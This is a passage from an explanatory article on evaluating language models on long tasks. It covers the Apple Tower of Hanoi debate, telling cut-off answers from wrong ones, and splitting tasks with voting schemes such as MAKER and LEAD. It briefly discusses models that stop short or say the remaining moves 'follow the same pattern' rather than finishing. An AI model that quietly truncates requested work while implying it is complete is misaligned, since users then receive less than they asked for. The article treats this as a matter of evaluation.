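Finally, Lawsen asked the models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact rate and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

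The rebuttal had serious faults of its own. Its first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the limit at about seven disks, just where the collapse begins. Readers objected that models don't do this. The second version withdrew the assumption and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. It also corrected the number of tokens per move, which the first version gave as five although its calculations used ten.

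The Decoder reported that Lawsen then explained that the rebuttal had been a joke, full of errors, and called its success "kind of scary". In a passage that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says that a researcher in the field had described conference submissions of about the same quality, so readers couldn't recognise the satire. Marcus dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

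In a revised version, the Apple team dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, so the objection about unsolvable puzzles holds even though it was made in a joke. However, it doesn't explain the failures at three pairs. The output limit explains only the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Cutting an answer short, whether the model reaches the limit or stops before it, would leave moves missing from the end rather than cause an illegal move in the middle.

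The short program shows that the models had the algorithm, but writing a program is a different task from carrying out its steps. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without the code interpreter it has in ordinary products. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who has students solve integrals by hand already knows the results and wants to test understanding. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The Apple results describe a model with room to reason but no tools, and are a poor guide to what the same model can do inside a scaffold.

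Chan also sees the shrinking reasoning as good judgement, since a model that can't reliably write out thousands of moves has reason not to try. This is possible, but the token counts alone don't show whether the model sensibly decided to stop or failed to keep going.

All these results come from models of early 2025 and can't be carried over to the models of late 2026. If a model moved disks as reliably as GPT-5 added numbers, it would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Another experiment used a separate model call for each move and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. The output limit matters more as models improve. Listing the moves for 14 disks takes about 164,000 tokens, but Claude Fable 5.1 can produce only 128,000 in one response, so it would fail that test even if it never made a mistake.

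### Telling a wrong answer from an unfinished one

An evaluator can avoid some false failures before the test by using an ordinary program to check that each puzzle has a solution, and by roughly estimating whether the answer and the reasoning will fit within the length limit. After the test, the evaluator needs to know why each response ended and where its first wrong step was. The software that serves a model normally reports whether a response ended by itself or hit the limit. A simulator can find the first wrong step in a puzzle, and separate tests for each file of the library program can show which file went wrong first.

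| What the record shows | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong step well before the end | An error in planning or execution | Give the model the correct state just before that step and ask for the next step several times |
| Correct steps until the response hits the limit | A cut-off | Raise the limit and run the task again |
| Correct steps, then a remark that the rest follows the same pattern | A refusal to write everything out | Ask explicitly for the full answer, or for a program that prints it |
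| Reasoning that fills the whole budget, with no answer | A cut-off, or a model going round in circles | Raise the limit and see whether the run ever finishes |

Runs that never finish can reverse the result of a study. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained some models to write a proof before judging whether a statement in formal logic was true, and others to answer immediately. The researchers then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs than any in their training. On the type of problem with the longest proofs, immediate answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate. Yet the models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts. They often reached no verdict, and much of their lower accuracy came from counting those runs as wrong.

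Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, propose scoring finished and unfinished runs separately. They stopped the model Qwen3-14B at fixed points in its reasoning and checked which answer it then gave the highest probability. On 500 multiple-choice questions, it was right 50% of the time with no reasoning, 60% after at most 512 tokens and 71% after at most 2,048. When it could finish, it was right 77% of the time. Many unfinished runs therefore contain a usable answer, so marking them all wrong would understate the model's ability.

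A tight token limit can also change which reasoning setting looks best. In the same study, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate at low or medium reasoning effort than at high effort with the same token limit. At the tightest limit, most of this advantage came from finishing sooner, and high effort could reach a higher final accuracy if allowed to finish. Carlon and colleagues therefore recommend separately reporting how often a model finishes correctly within the limit and how good its answer is when the limit cuts it off.

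An evaluator can stop a run on a multiple-choice question and ask for the model's best answer, but a half-written library program doesn't contain a best answer. In that case, the evaluator can have the model continue from the last correct file in a new call. If the model then finishes the program, the original failure had more to do with length than with any single step. But the run no longer counts as one-pass generation, and if a person identified the last correct file, that person did part of the checking.

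## How does splitting a task let a model finish it?

Splitting a task helps a model finish it when each part can be tested and retried separately. Suppose a model gets each of the eight files of the library program right 90% of the time. Without retries, it will get all eight right in about 43% of attempts, whether it writes them in one call or in eight. If tests catch every faulty file and the model may try each file up to three times, a file fails only once in 1,000 and the whole program works about 99% of the time. Three attempts at the whole program would yield a working one only about 82% of the time, because a single faulty file makes the whole attempt fail.

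Splitting can also raise the success rate on each segment. A fresh call can leave out the model's earlier mistakes and so avoid the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. The parts of a task may also be easier to learn than the whole. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the training data include intermediate results. Their proof requires that the task break down into simple parts that each depend on only a fixed number of earlier results.

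### The operations in order

Someone or something must first choose the segments. One way is to divide the data and apply the same operation to each portion, as when several people each add up one page of a long bill. Another is to apply different operations to the same material, as when one file of the library program handles loans and another handles fines. Smaller segments are easier to get right, but there are more of them to coordinate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that the right amount of splitting depends on how uncertain the task is.

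The next decision is what state to pass on, meaning the information a call needs from earlier calls. For the file on fines, this could be the full text of the seven other files or a list of their functions and what each one expects. The model has to guess if it gets too little state, but too much brings back the old mistakes and distractions. Length isn't the only problem, since *LEAD* (2026) found that giving every step its own call improved reliability more than trimming old text from the context.

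The model then generates the segments, in parallel if they are independent and in sequence if one needs another's result. A check can follow each segment, such as a test, a rule about the format, a second model call that reviews the first, or a comparison of several answers to the same segment. Later calls build on whatever passes, so a fault the check misses can spread.

The last step is to join the outputs. If they are lists, a few lines of ordinary code can append one to another. If the parts have to fit together in more complicated ways, as the files of a program do, joining them can be a separate task that the model may have to do in another call.

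### From hand-written examples to splits by the model

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested task splitting with GPT-3 on functions defined in terms of other functions. In one kind of call, the model listed the values it needed first. In another, it combined those values once they were known. At the simplest level, accuracy rose from 2.8% for direct answers to 22% with splitting. Two levels up, accuracy was zero for direct answers and 0.9% with splitting. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, even with written-out example solutions in the prompt. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps were still too hard and that the examples left some of them implicit.

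The best-known early method is least-to-most prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a later version of GPT-3. The model first splits the problem into a list of easier questions, using human-written examples of such splits as a guide. It then answers the questions in order, and each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. For instance, to join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine" and gets "ke", then adds the "g".

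On lists of 12 words, this gave the right string 74% of the time, compared with 32% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Adding more examples to the chain-of-thought prompt raised its score only to 38%. In most of the remaining errors, the model found the right last letter but dropped or doubled a letter when adding it to the string.

The gain was larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Accuracy on long commands rose from 16% to 99.7%. But people had written eight examples of how to split commands and fourteen of how to translate the pieces, choosing the fourteen to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. The model wrote its answers in a shorthand that a script then expanded.

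School-level maths problems have no such uniform structure, and least-to-most prompting raised accuracy on them only from 61% to 62%. The model split and solved each problem in a single call. When the researchers wrote the split themselves, the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed. Zhou and colleagues were not surprised, because breaking such a problem into easy parts more or less solves it. They also found that examples of splits for one kind of problem did not carry over well to another.

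Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies leaves more of the splitting to the model. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, three kinds of prompt:

- The splitting prompt asks for a list of sub-problems, or for the reply "This is a unit problem" if the problem is simple enough to solve directly. The model then tries to split each sub-problem again.
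- The solving prompt contains one unit problem, which the model answers with a chain of thought.
- The merging prompt contains a problem, its sub-problems and their answers, and asks for the answer to the whole.

The solver of a sub-problem doesn't see the original task, so the model has to copy all the necessary data and instructions into each sub-problem. The model can also label a sub-problem and refer to it in another one. For example, "Reverse the following list: {P-1}" makes the scaffold solve P-1 first and insert the result.

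In one version of the experiment, the model had to pick out the letter at a given position in each word of a list and write the letters in order. The examples in its prompts came from a mixture of other tasks. The model also solved the problems with a chain of thought, repeating this enough times to use a similar amount of computation and then choosing the most consistent answer. The chain of thought did better on short lists, but splitting the task did better once the lists reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, which required the model to order its sub-problems, this change came between five and seven words.

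Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues explain why splitting doesn't help with easy problems. Let d be the probability that the model splits a problem correctly, g the probability that it merges the answers correctly, and u₁ to u_w the probabilities that it solves each of the w parts. The probability of a correct final answer is then

d · g · u₁ · u₂ · … · u_w.

None of these factors can exceed 1. If the model solves a problem directly 80% of the time, splitting can help only if d · g is above 80% and the model solves each part more than 80% of the time. The formula no longer holds if the model repairs mistakes while merging, which the merging prompt encourages. When the model found a broken sub-problem, it solved the original problem directly, so a correct answer that the final score credits to splitting may have come from solving the whole problem in one pass during merging.

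The method beat chain of thought but still wasn't reliable. With the general examples, accuracy was 93% on lists of five words, 42% on lists of 50 and 11% on lists of 90. Each 90-word list took about 26 model calls. At that length, the model solved 90% of units and merged 81% of answers correctly, and nothing outside the model checked the intermediate results. With examples from the task itself, accuracy on 90-word lists was 45%.

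### Is it harder to find the split or to solve the parts?

In these experiments, the model almost always split the task correctly, and the errors came from solving the parts and merging the results. But cutting a list in half takes no insight, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks where the split is hard to find.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated the two abilities in *Divide-or-Conquer?* by having one model write the sub-questions and another answer them. They used GPT-3.5 and a much weaker open model, Vicuna-13B, on maths word problems and on questions about a passage of text. The scores below are out of 100.

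| Model that splits | Model that solves | Maths problems | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65 | 56 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 63 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | 28 | 21 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 29 | 21 |

Replacing the solver with the weaker model lowered the score far more than replacing the splitter did. Splitting was also easier to teach. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on GPT-3.5's splits, the pair scored 67 on the maths problems, slightly more than GPT-3.5 scored with its own splits. When they instead fine-tuned Vicuna on GPT-3.5's solutions and used it as the solver, the score was only 49. A splitter trained on passages also worked well on maths, but a solver trained on passages did not. Wu and colleagues think this is because solving requires a lot of stored knowledge, whereas splitting mostly requires understanding the question.

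These were short problems with at most three sub-questions, and a strong solver can make up for a poor split. GPT-4 scored 88.5 on the maths problems when it used Vicuna's splits and 90.5 when it used GPT-3.5's. These results don't show that planning a week of programming is easier than doing it.

Studies of longer tasks disagree about how much planning and execution each contribute to failure. *LEAD* attributes many failures to execution rather than planning, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models lost count even when given the plan. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, call planning a primary bottleneck for agents. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found both problems. In that study, the model chose one of four planning styles, such as a fixed sequence or a search, and an ordinary program then ran the task in that style. This largely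 stopped agents from straying from their plans, but the models still couldn't reliably choose the style that worked best.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Adding up a list or moving disks by a known rule requires almost no planning, so nearly every failure is a failure of execution. In a word problem or unfamiliar code, finding the parts can be most of the work. An evaluator who supplies the split therefore provides little of the solution in the first case and perhaps nearly all of it in the second. A record of the run can help evaluators tell whether a failure came from planning or execution. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, labels an error differently depending on whether the agent broke the goal into the wrong sub-steps or had a sound plan and took a wrong action.

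### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) pushed splitting to an extreme on a task where the split is obvious and each step is easy. They used the same Tower of Hanoi puzzle as the Apple team, with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves to solve. Their system, MAKER, requests only one move per call and requests each move several times.

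A program collects answers to the same step until one of them has k more votes than any other. It then accepts that answer and goes on to the next step. Let p be the per-step success rate, and assume that every wrong answer is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Each new answer moves the correct one a vote further ahead with probability p and a vote back with probability 1 − p. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem. The correct answer gets k votes ahead before the wrong one does with probability

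1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

As long as p is above one half, a large enough k brings this as close to 1 as anyone likes.

Now let s be the number of steps in the whole task and m the number of steps that the model performs in each call. There are s/m calls to get right, so the probability of full success is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m).

The expression inside the brackets doesn't depend on m. A call with m steps gets them all right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the only competing answer has one particular mistake, which has probability (1 − p)·p^(m−1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives (1 − p)/p. Long segments leave fewer votes to win, so the formula might seem to favour them. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption makes long segments look better than they are, because long segments can go wrong in many more ways.

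Long segments do badly on cost. If c is the cost of generating one step, an answer with m steps costs c·m. Only a fraction p^(m−1) of answers match either of the two candidates, so most long answers cast no useful vote. Each useful vote moves the correct answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average, which means that a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) of them. Multiplying all this by the s/m segments gives

cost ≈ c·s·k / (p^(m−1)·(2p − 1)).

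Since p is less than 1, dividing by p^(m−1) makes the cost grow exponentially with m. At p = 0.99 and a fixed lead, the task costs 2.7 times as much with calls of 100 steps as with calls of one step, and about 23,000 times as much with calls of 1,000 steps. The cost rises because long answers rarely agree in every detail, even when each step is easy.

When m = 1, the exponential term disappears and the cost is proportional to s·k. The lead also has to grow with the length of the task, but only slowly. To succeed with a target probability t, the smallest lead that is enough is

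k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up,

which grows in proportion to ln s. At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The total cost therefore grows as s ln s, hardly faster than the task itself.

For the 20-disk puzzle with one move per call and p = 0.99, the formula gives these results:

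| Lead k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three takes about a third more computation and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. These calculations assume that p is the same at every step and that repeated answers to one step are independent. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

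### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of steps. The prompt included a rule that determines every move, so they knew the right answers in advance. The error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks, and small models without a reasoning mode did about as well as more advanced ones. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked cheaper, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

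According to the formula, this model needed a lead of three to reach a 95% chance of success. That lead is enough only if the model makes fewer than about one error in 275 steps. Its error rate in the full run was on the order of one in 1,000 for answers of normal length.

The model had no tools but could reason in writing before giving each move. A short answer took 256 tokens. The program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the format, then prompted the model again. Early trials had shown that a confused model tends to ramble. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves when the rule should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the call's 2,048-token limit. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

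Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing errors that clustered on certain steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often with a high token limit and a program that repaired badly formatted answers, and strict discarding reduced it. If only a fraction v of answers survives, the cost rises by a factor of 1/v.

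The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million calls. Voting settled most steps within the first three rounds, but one step took 18. Meyerson and colleagues print examples of wrong answers for that step, in which the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. They found no obvious reason why that step was so much harder than the others.

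### What people supplied

Every prompt includes a strategy with two rules. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. These rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks. According to Meyerson and colleagues, this is the strategy models most often suggest when they aren't given one, but in the run the model didn't have to come up with it. People and the software they wrote also did much of the other work.

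| Operation | What people or their program did | What gpt-4.1-mini did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the segments | Fixed the step size at one move per call | Nothing |
| Deciding what state to pass | Chose the previous move and the current position, written as three lists of disks | Nothing |
| Generating each segment | Put the rules of the puzzle and the strategy in every prompt | Worked out one move and the position after it |
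| Checking | Set the token limit, required a position with each of the 20 disks exactly once, and counted votes | Gave repeated answers to the same prompt |
| Joining | Copied the winning position into the next prompt and collected the moves | Wrote the position that the next call started from |

The check on the 20 disks was specific to this puzzle, although it did not test whether a move was legal. People also knew how many moves the solution needed and used known answers to choose the model and the lead. An evaluator could not use known answers to make those choices on a task that nobody had solved.

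The run shows that gpt-4.1-mini, on its own, can apply a two-rule procedure to a written position and update the position correctly about 999 times in 1,000. At that rate, without votes or checks, it would fail at even the ten-disk puzzle more often than not. The run does not show that the model could have chosen the step size or worked out what information each call needed. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan and names planning as a next step.

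The run also supports interpreting the Apple team's Tower of Hanoi results as failures of execution. A small model without a reasoning mode followed an algorithm for a million moves when a program kept track of its place and corrected its occasional errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and algorithms differed. But the models that generated the solution in one pass probably had trouble sustaining the procedure, since they could easily make the individual moves.

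Meyerson and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the model did the splitting. To multiply two large numbers, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break the problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. Further calls to the same model voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. People designed the roles, the voting and the limit on how many times a problem could be split, but the model chose where to split it. This modest result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a general scaffold than the million perfect moves are.

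## When does splitting fail or make results worse?

Voting worked in the million-move run because gpt-4.1-mini was usually right at every step of Tower of Hanoi. Other tasks contain a few steps that a given model usually gets wrong, and the same method can fail completely on those tasks.

### Hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé tested splitting on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, two of the Apple team's puzzles. They used four reasoning models without tools: o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every prompt contained a plan. The plan for Checkers Jumping was more complete than the Apple team's pseudocode because it included three patterns that lead to a dead end and an instruction to make any legal move that avoids them.

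The models generated solutions in three ways:

- In one-pass generation, the model wrote every move and the board after it in a single response.
- With restarts, the model made as many moves as it chose to, and a program then gave it the resulting board in a new call.
- With one call per step, the model saw only the current board and returned one move and the next board.

Using one call per step generally gave the best results. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never rose above 8% at any step, which is low enough for voting to correct. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had error rates near zero, but with 12 or more checkers a side, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at a few steps. GPT-5.2 had such steps with 15 a side.

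When the models made mistakes, they had usually chosen the right move but written the new board incorrectly. At its hardest steps with 13 checkers a side, o4-mini tended to leave a checker out of a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones.

Voting makes results worse when a model gives the same wrong answer to a step more often than the right one. Suppose a model gets every step of a 195-move puzzle right except one, where it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Its average success rate per step is 99.7%, and without voting it completes 40% of runs. If the program samples answers at each step until one leads by three votes, the wrong answer usually wins at the hard step, and the model completes only 23% of runs. Requiring a lead of ten brings this below 2%. If the same errors were spread evenly over the 195 steps, a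 lead of three would make failure extremely rare.

With one call per step, the model also cannot recover from the error. The next call receives the board with the checker missing as the current position and has no earlier board for comparison. In a longer response, the model could at least detect that a checker had disappeared.

The table gives the share of runs, usually out of 50, that solved Checkers Jumping. Its last column shows the remedy Pushkin and Abbé propose.

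| Model | Checkers a side | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
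| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and nearly all with 16. An evaluator who tested only one size could have concluded that voting works or that it is useless, depending on the size. The hard steps also differed between models, so a vote among several models might get past steps that a single model fails on its own. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not test it.

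A simpler fix may be to filter out invalid positions. In the million-move run, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé left such filters out of their comparison, and they doubt that filters would catch mistakes a model makes confidently. But a program that counts checkers would reject the boards they print as typical errors. Their results are good evidence that voting alone fails on hard steps, but weaker evidence against combining voting with a check designed for the puzzle, although people would have supplied that check.

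### Looking several steps ahead

LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, lets the model see a little more of the task when a step looks difficult. It handles each step as follows:

1. The program requests several one-step answers, as many as there are checkers on a side. If they all agree, it accepts the answer and moves on.
2. If they disagree, the program asks for the next eight steps instead, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it.
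3. If a response that started from the earlier board contradicts the move already accepted, the program discards it and asks again.
4. Each remaining response casts a vote on the disputed step. The program keeps asking until one answer leads by three votes.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers a side shows why this helps. The model got that step right half the time when its response started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. In the responses that started one step earlier, accuracy was already 74% on the first move and hardly changed over the next seven, so nearly all the failures began with the first move. The program discards these failures because they contradict the accepted move, and the remaining votes are almost always correct.

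GPT-5.2 could evidently make the hard move in the middle of a sequence but not reliably at the start of one. This also explains why, contrary to the general result, it did better on larger puzzles with restarts than with one call per step. Pushkin and Abbé think that restarts let the model begin at an easy position and continue correctly through the hard ones, whereas one call per step makes it begin afresh at every hard step. Sinha and colleagues found that a record full of mistakes leads to more mistakes, and here a short record of correct moves helped the model keep making correct ones.

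LEAD also has limits. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps, which is one reason to use it only on disputed steps. With 14 checkers a side, Qwen3-235B did better with plain voting than with LEAD, although the paper describes LEAD as consistently better. Because the program accepts unanimous answers, it can also accept a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. If o4-mini made the same mistake 99% of the time at some step, all 13 answers would agree on it in about 88% of attempts. LEAD also requires many calls. With 13 checkers a side, the first round alone takes 2,535, because it collects 13 answers for each of 195 steps.

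With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% using the same plan when the program showed it more of the sequence at a time. This is the most important comparison for an evaluator, because it means that failure under one way of splitting is poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

### Splitting a long input

The whole state of a puzzle fits on one line, so a fresh call needs very little from earlier ones. A long text is harder to split because the information needed to understand one passage may be in another. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM*, studied systems in which worker models each read one chunk of a text and a manager model combines their answers. They measure how much of the ideal score such a system keeps, and write this fraction as a product:

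ρ = ρ_task · ρ_agg · ρ_model.

- ρ_task is the fraction that the best possible manager would keep if every worker did its part perfectly. It is low when the split itself loses information.
- ρ_agg compares the actual manager with the best possible one, again with perfect workers. It is low when the manager combines good answers badly.
- ρ_model compares the system's score with real workers to its score with perfect ones. It is low when workers make mistakes on their own chunks.

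Splitting can fail even with perfect workers and a perfect manager if the workers return too little information. For example, if the task is to find the second smallest number in a long list and each worker returns only the second smallest number in its chunk, the right answer may never reach the manager, because it may be the smallest in its own chunk. Having each worker return its two smallest numbers solves the problem. In this system, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, produced this solution and wrote the prompts for the workers and the manager. It could revise the prompts once based on mistakes on practice data, but identifying those mistakes requires someone to have supplied the right answers.

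Xu and colleagues prove that, for long enough texts, weaker models reading chunks will beat a stronger model reading the whole text if two conditions hold. First, the stronger model's loss, −ln ρ, must grow faster than linearly with the length of the text. Second, the chunks must have a fixed size, and there must be a limit on the loss each one adds, including the loss from combining. The chunked system's total loss then grows at most linearly, so the stronger model's loss eventually exceeds it. This result follows largely from the conditions, and the proof doesn't establish how long the text has to be.

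The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The chunks ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Task | Whole text | Lowest score with chunks | Highest score with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 9 | 39 | 57 |
| Look up the value stored under a key | 15 | 91 | 100 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 56 | 41 | 63 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 18 | 4 | 17 |

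On the number task, GPT-4o scored 33 when it read the whole list, and Llama beat that score with every chunk size. It did so even though GPT-4o's loss didn't clearly meet the condition in the proof, which is possible because the proof's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11, slightly less than double, as the list doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The comparison doesn't show that Llama is the more capable model, because Llama had a planner, a split and a manager, and GPT-4o had none of them. On the lookup task, GPT-4o scored 100 without a split, so splitting couldn't improve its score.

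Chunk size mattered a lot on the open questions. Only chunks of 16,000 tokens clearly beat reading the whole text. Chunks of 1,000 tokens lowered the score from 56 to 44, and chunks of 64,000 lowered it to 41. Xu and colleagues found that they could pick a good size by trying each one on just five documents, but this too is a form of help, since someone needs to have the answers for those documents.

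On the masked-character task, every chunk size did worse than the whole text, and small chunks did worst. Identifying the speaker requires combining clues from many conversations, and a worker given one scene has few of them. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference, presumably because the clues were much farther apart. A better manager could not have fixed this unless the workers had passed on most of the script.

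The main models in these tests all date from 2024, so the lengths at which they failed don't apply to the models of late 2026. But the dependence between distant parts is a property of the task, so a better model doesn't remove it.

### Long outputs and the cost of joining

Splitting a long output can help even without checks or retries if the model's error rate rises with length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* by having models repeat one simple operation N times. The tasks were shifting every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (matrices from quantum mechanics that multiply according to a small fixed table). Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each did at least one task. They had no tools and received ten problems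 per prompt, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Hou and colleagues describe the decline with the law

A(N) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the error rate on a single operation and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added operation. If α = 1, the error rate is constant. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which look harmless but compound. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, a model gets 50 operations right 88% of the time, 100 operations 49% of the time and 200 almost never. With a constant error rate of 0.001, it would still get 200 right 82% of the time.

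This exact formula shouldn't carry much weight, because three other curves fit the data about as well, and one fit better on 14 of the 19 combinations. The data do show that accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate, and roughly where it reaches 50%. It reached 50% at between 7 and 344 operations, far too short for the context window to be the cause. Differences between good and bad runs can't explain the pattern either, because they would make accuracy fall more slowly at great lengths. Hou and colleagues do not settle what the mechanism is.

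If the model handles the task in k equal segments, the law gives

A_split = θ · [A(N/k)]^k = θ · exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N/k−1)),

where θ is the factor by which the extra work of splitting and joining reduces success. Splitting therefore helps when

ln(1/θ) < β₀ · N · (α^(N−1) − α^(N/k−1)).

The left side is the loss from the extra work, and the right side is the loss that shorter segments avoid. If α = 1, the right side is zero and splitting alone can't help. In the example above, with perfect joining, two segments raise the success rate on 100 operations from 49% to 77%. If θ is 0.82, two segments raise the success rate only when the task is longer than about 79 operations.

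Hou and colleagues also prove that splitting is certain to help, under this law, once

N ≥ 1 + [ln(1 − 2 · ln θ / β₀) + ln 2 / (1 − 1/k)] / ln α.

This guarantee is too conservative to be of much use. In the same example, it applies only at 373 operations or more, where the model would almost always fail with or without the split.

They then tried splitting on the Pauli task, with the model doing the splitting, the multiplying and the joining. The results matched the law only roughly:

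| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Problems split correctly into two segments | 99% | 98% |
| Problems split correctly into three segments | 99% | 76% |
| Correct joining of two correct segments | 99.8% | 82% |
| Correct joining of three correct segments | 99.5% | 76% |
| Chance that all segments were right, compared with the law | 3–6% higher | 25–31% lower |

For Pro, the task length at which accuracy was 50% rose from about 80 operations to 136 with two segments, but only to 155 with three. Flash lost much of the benefit of splitting when it joined the segments' products. Each product includes a factor of 1, −1, i or −i, and the model has to multiply these factors together. When Hou and colleagues ignored this factor in grading, neither model lost anything in joining. So a split that helps a strong model can do little for a weaker one, even when both can handle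 most of the segments.

### How much should each call do?

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between shorter segments and fewer calls on nested tasks, where finishing one part requires finishing another inside it. They gave 11 open models a list of one-line functions. Each function in a chain called the next and added 1, 2 or 3 to the result. The model had to give the final value in at most eight tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought.

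In one call, eight models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families were right 88–100% of the time on a single function but 1–15% of the time on a chain of eight functions. A program then split the chain, sending one function per call, starting with the innermost, and inserting each returned value into the next prompt. This raised accuracy on chains of eight to 43–99%.

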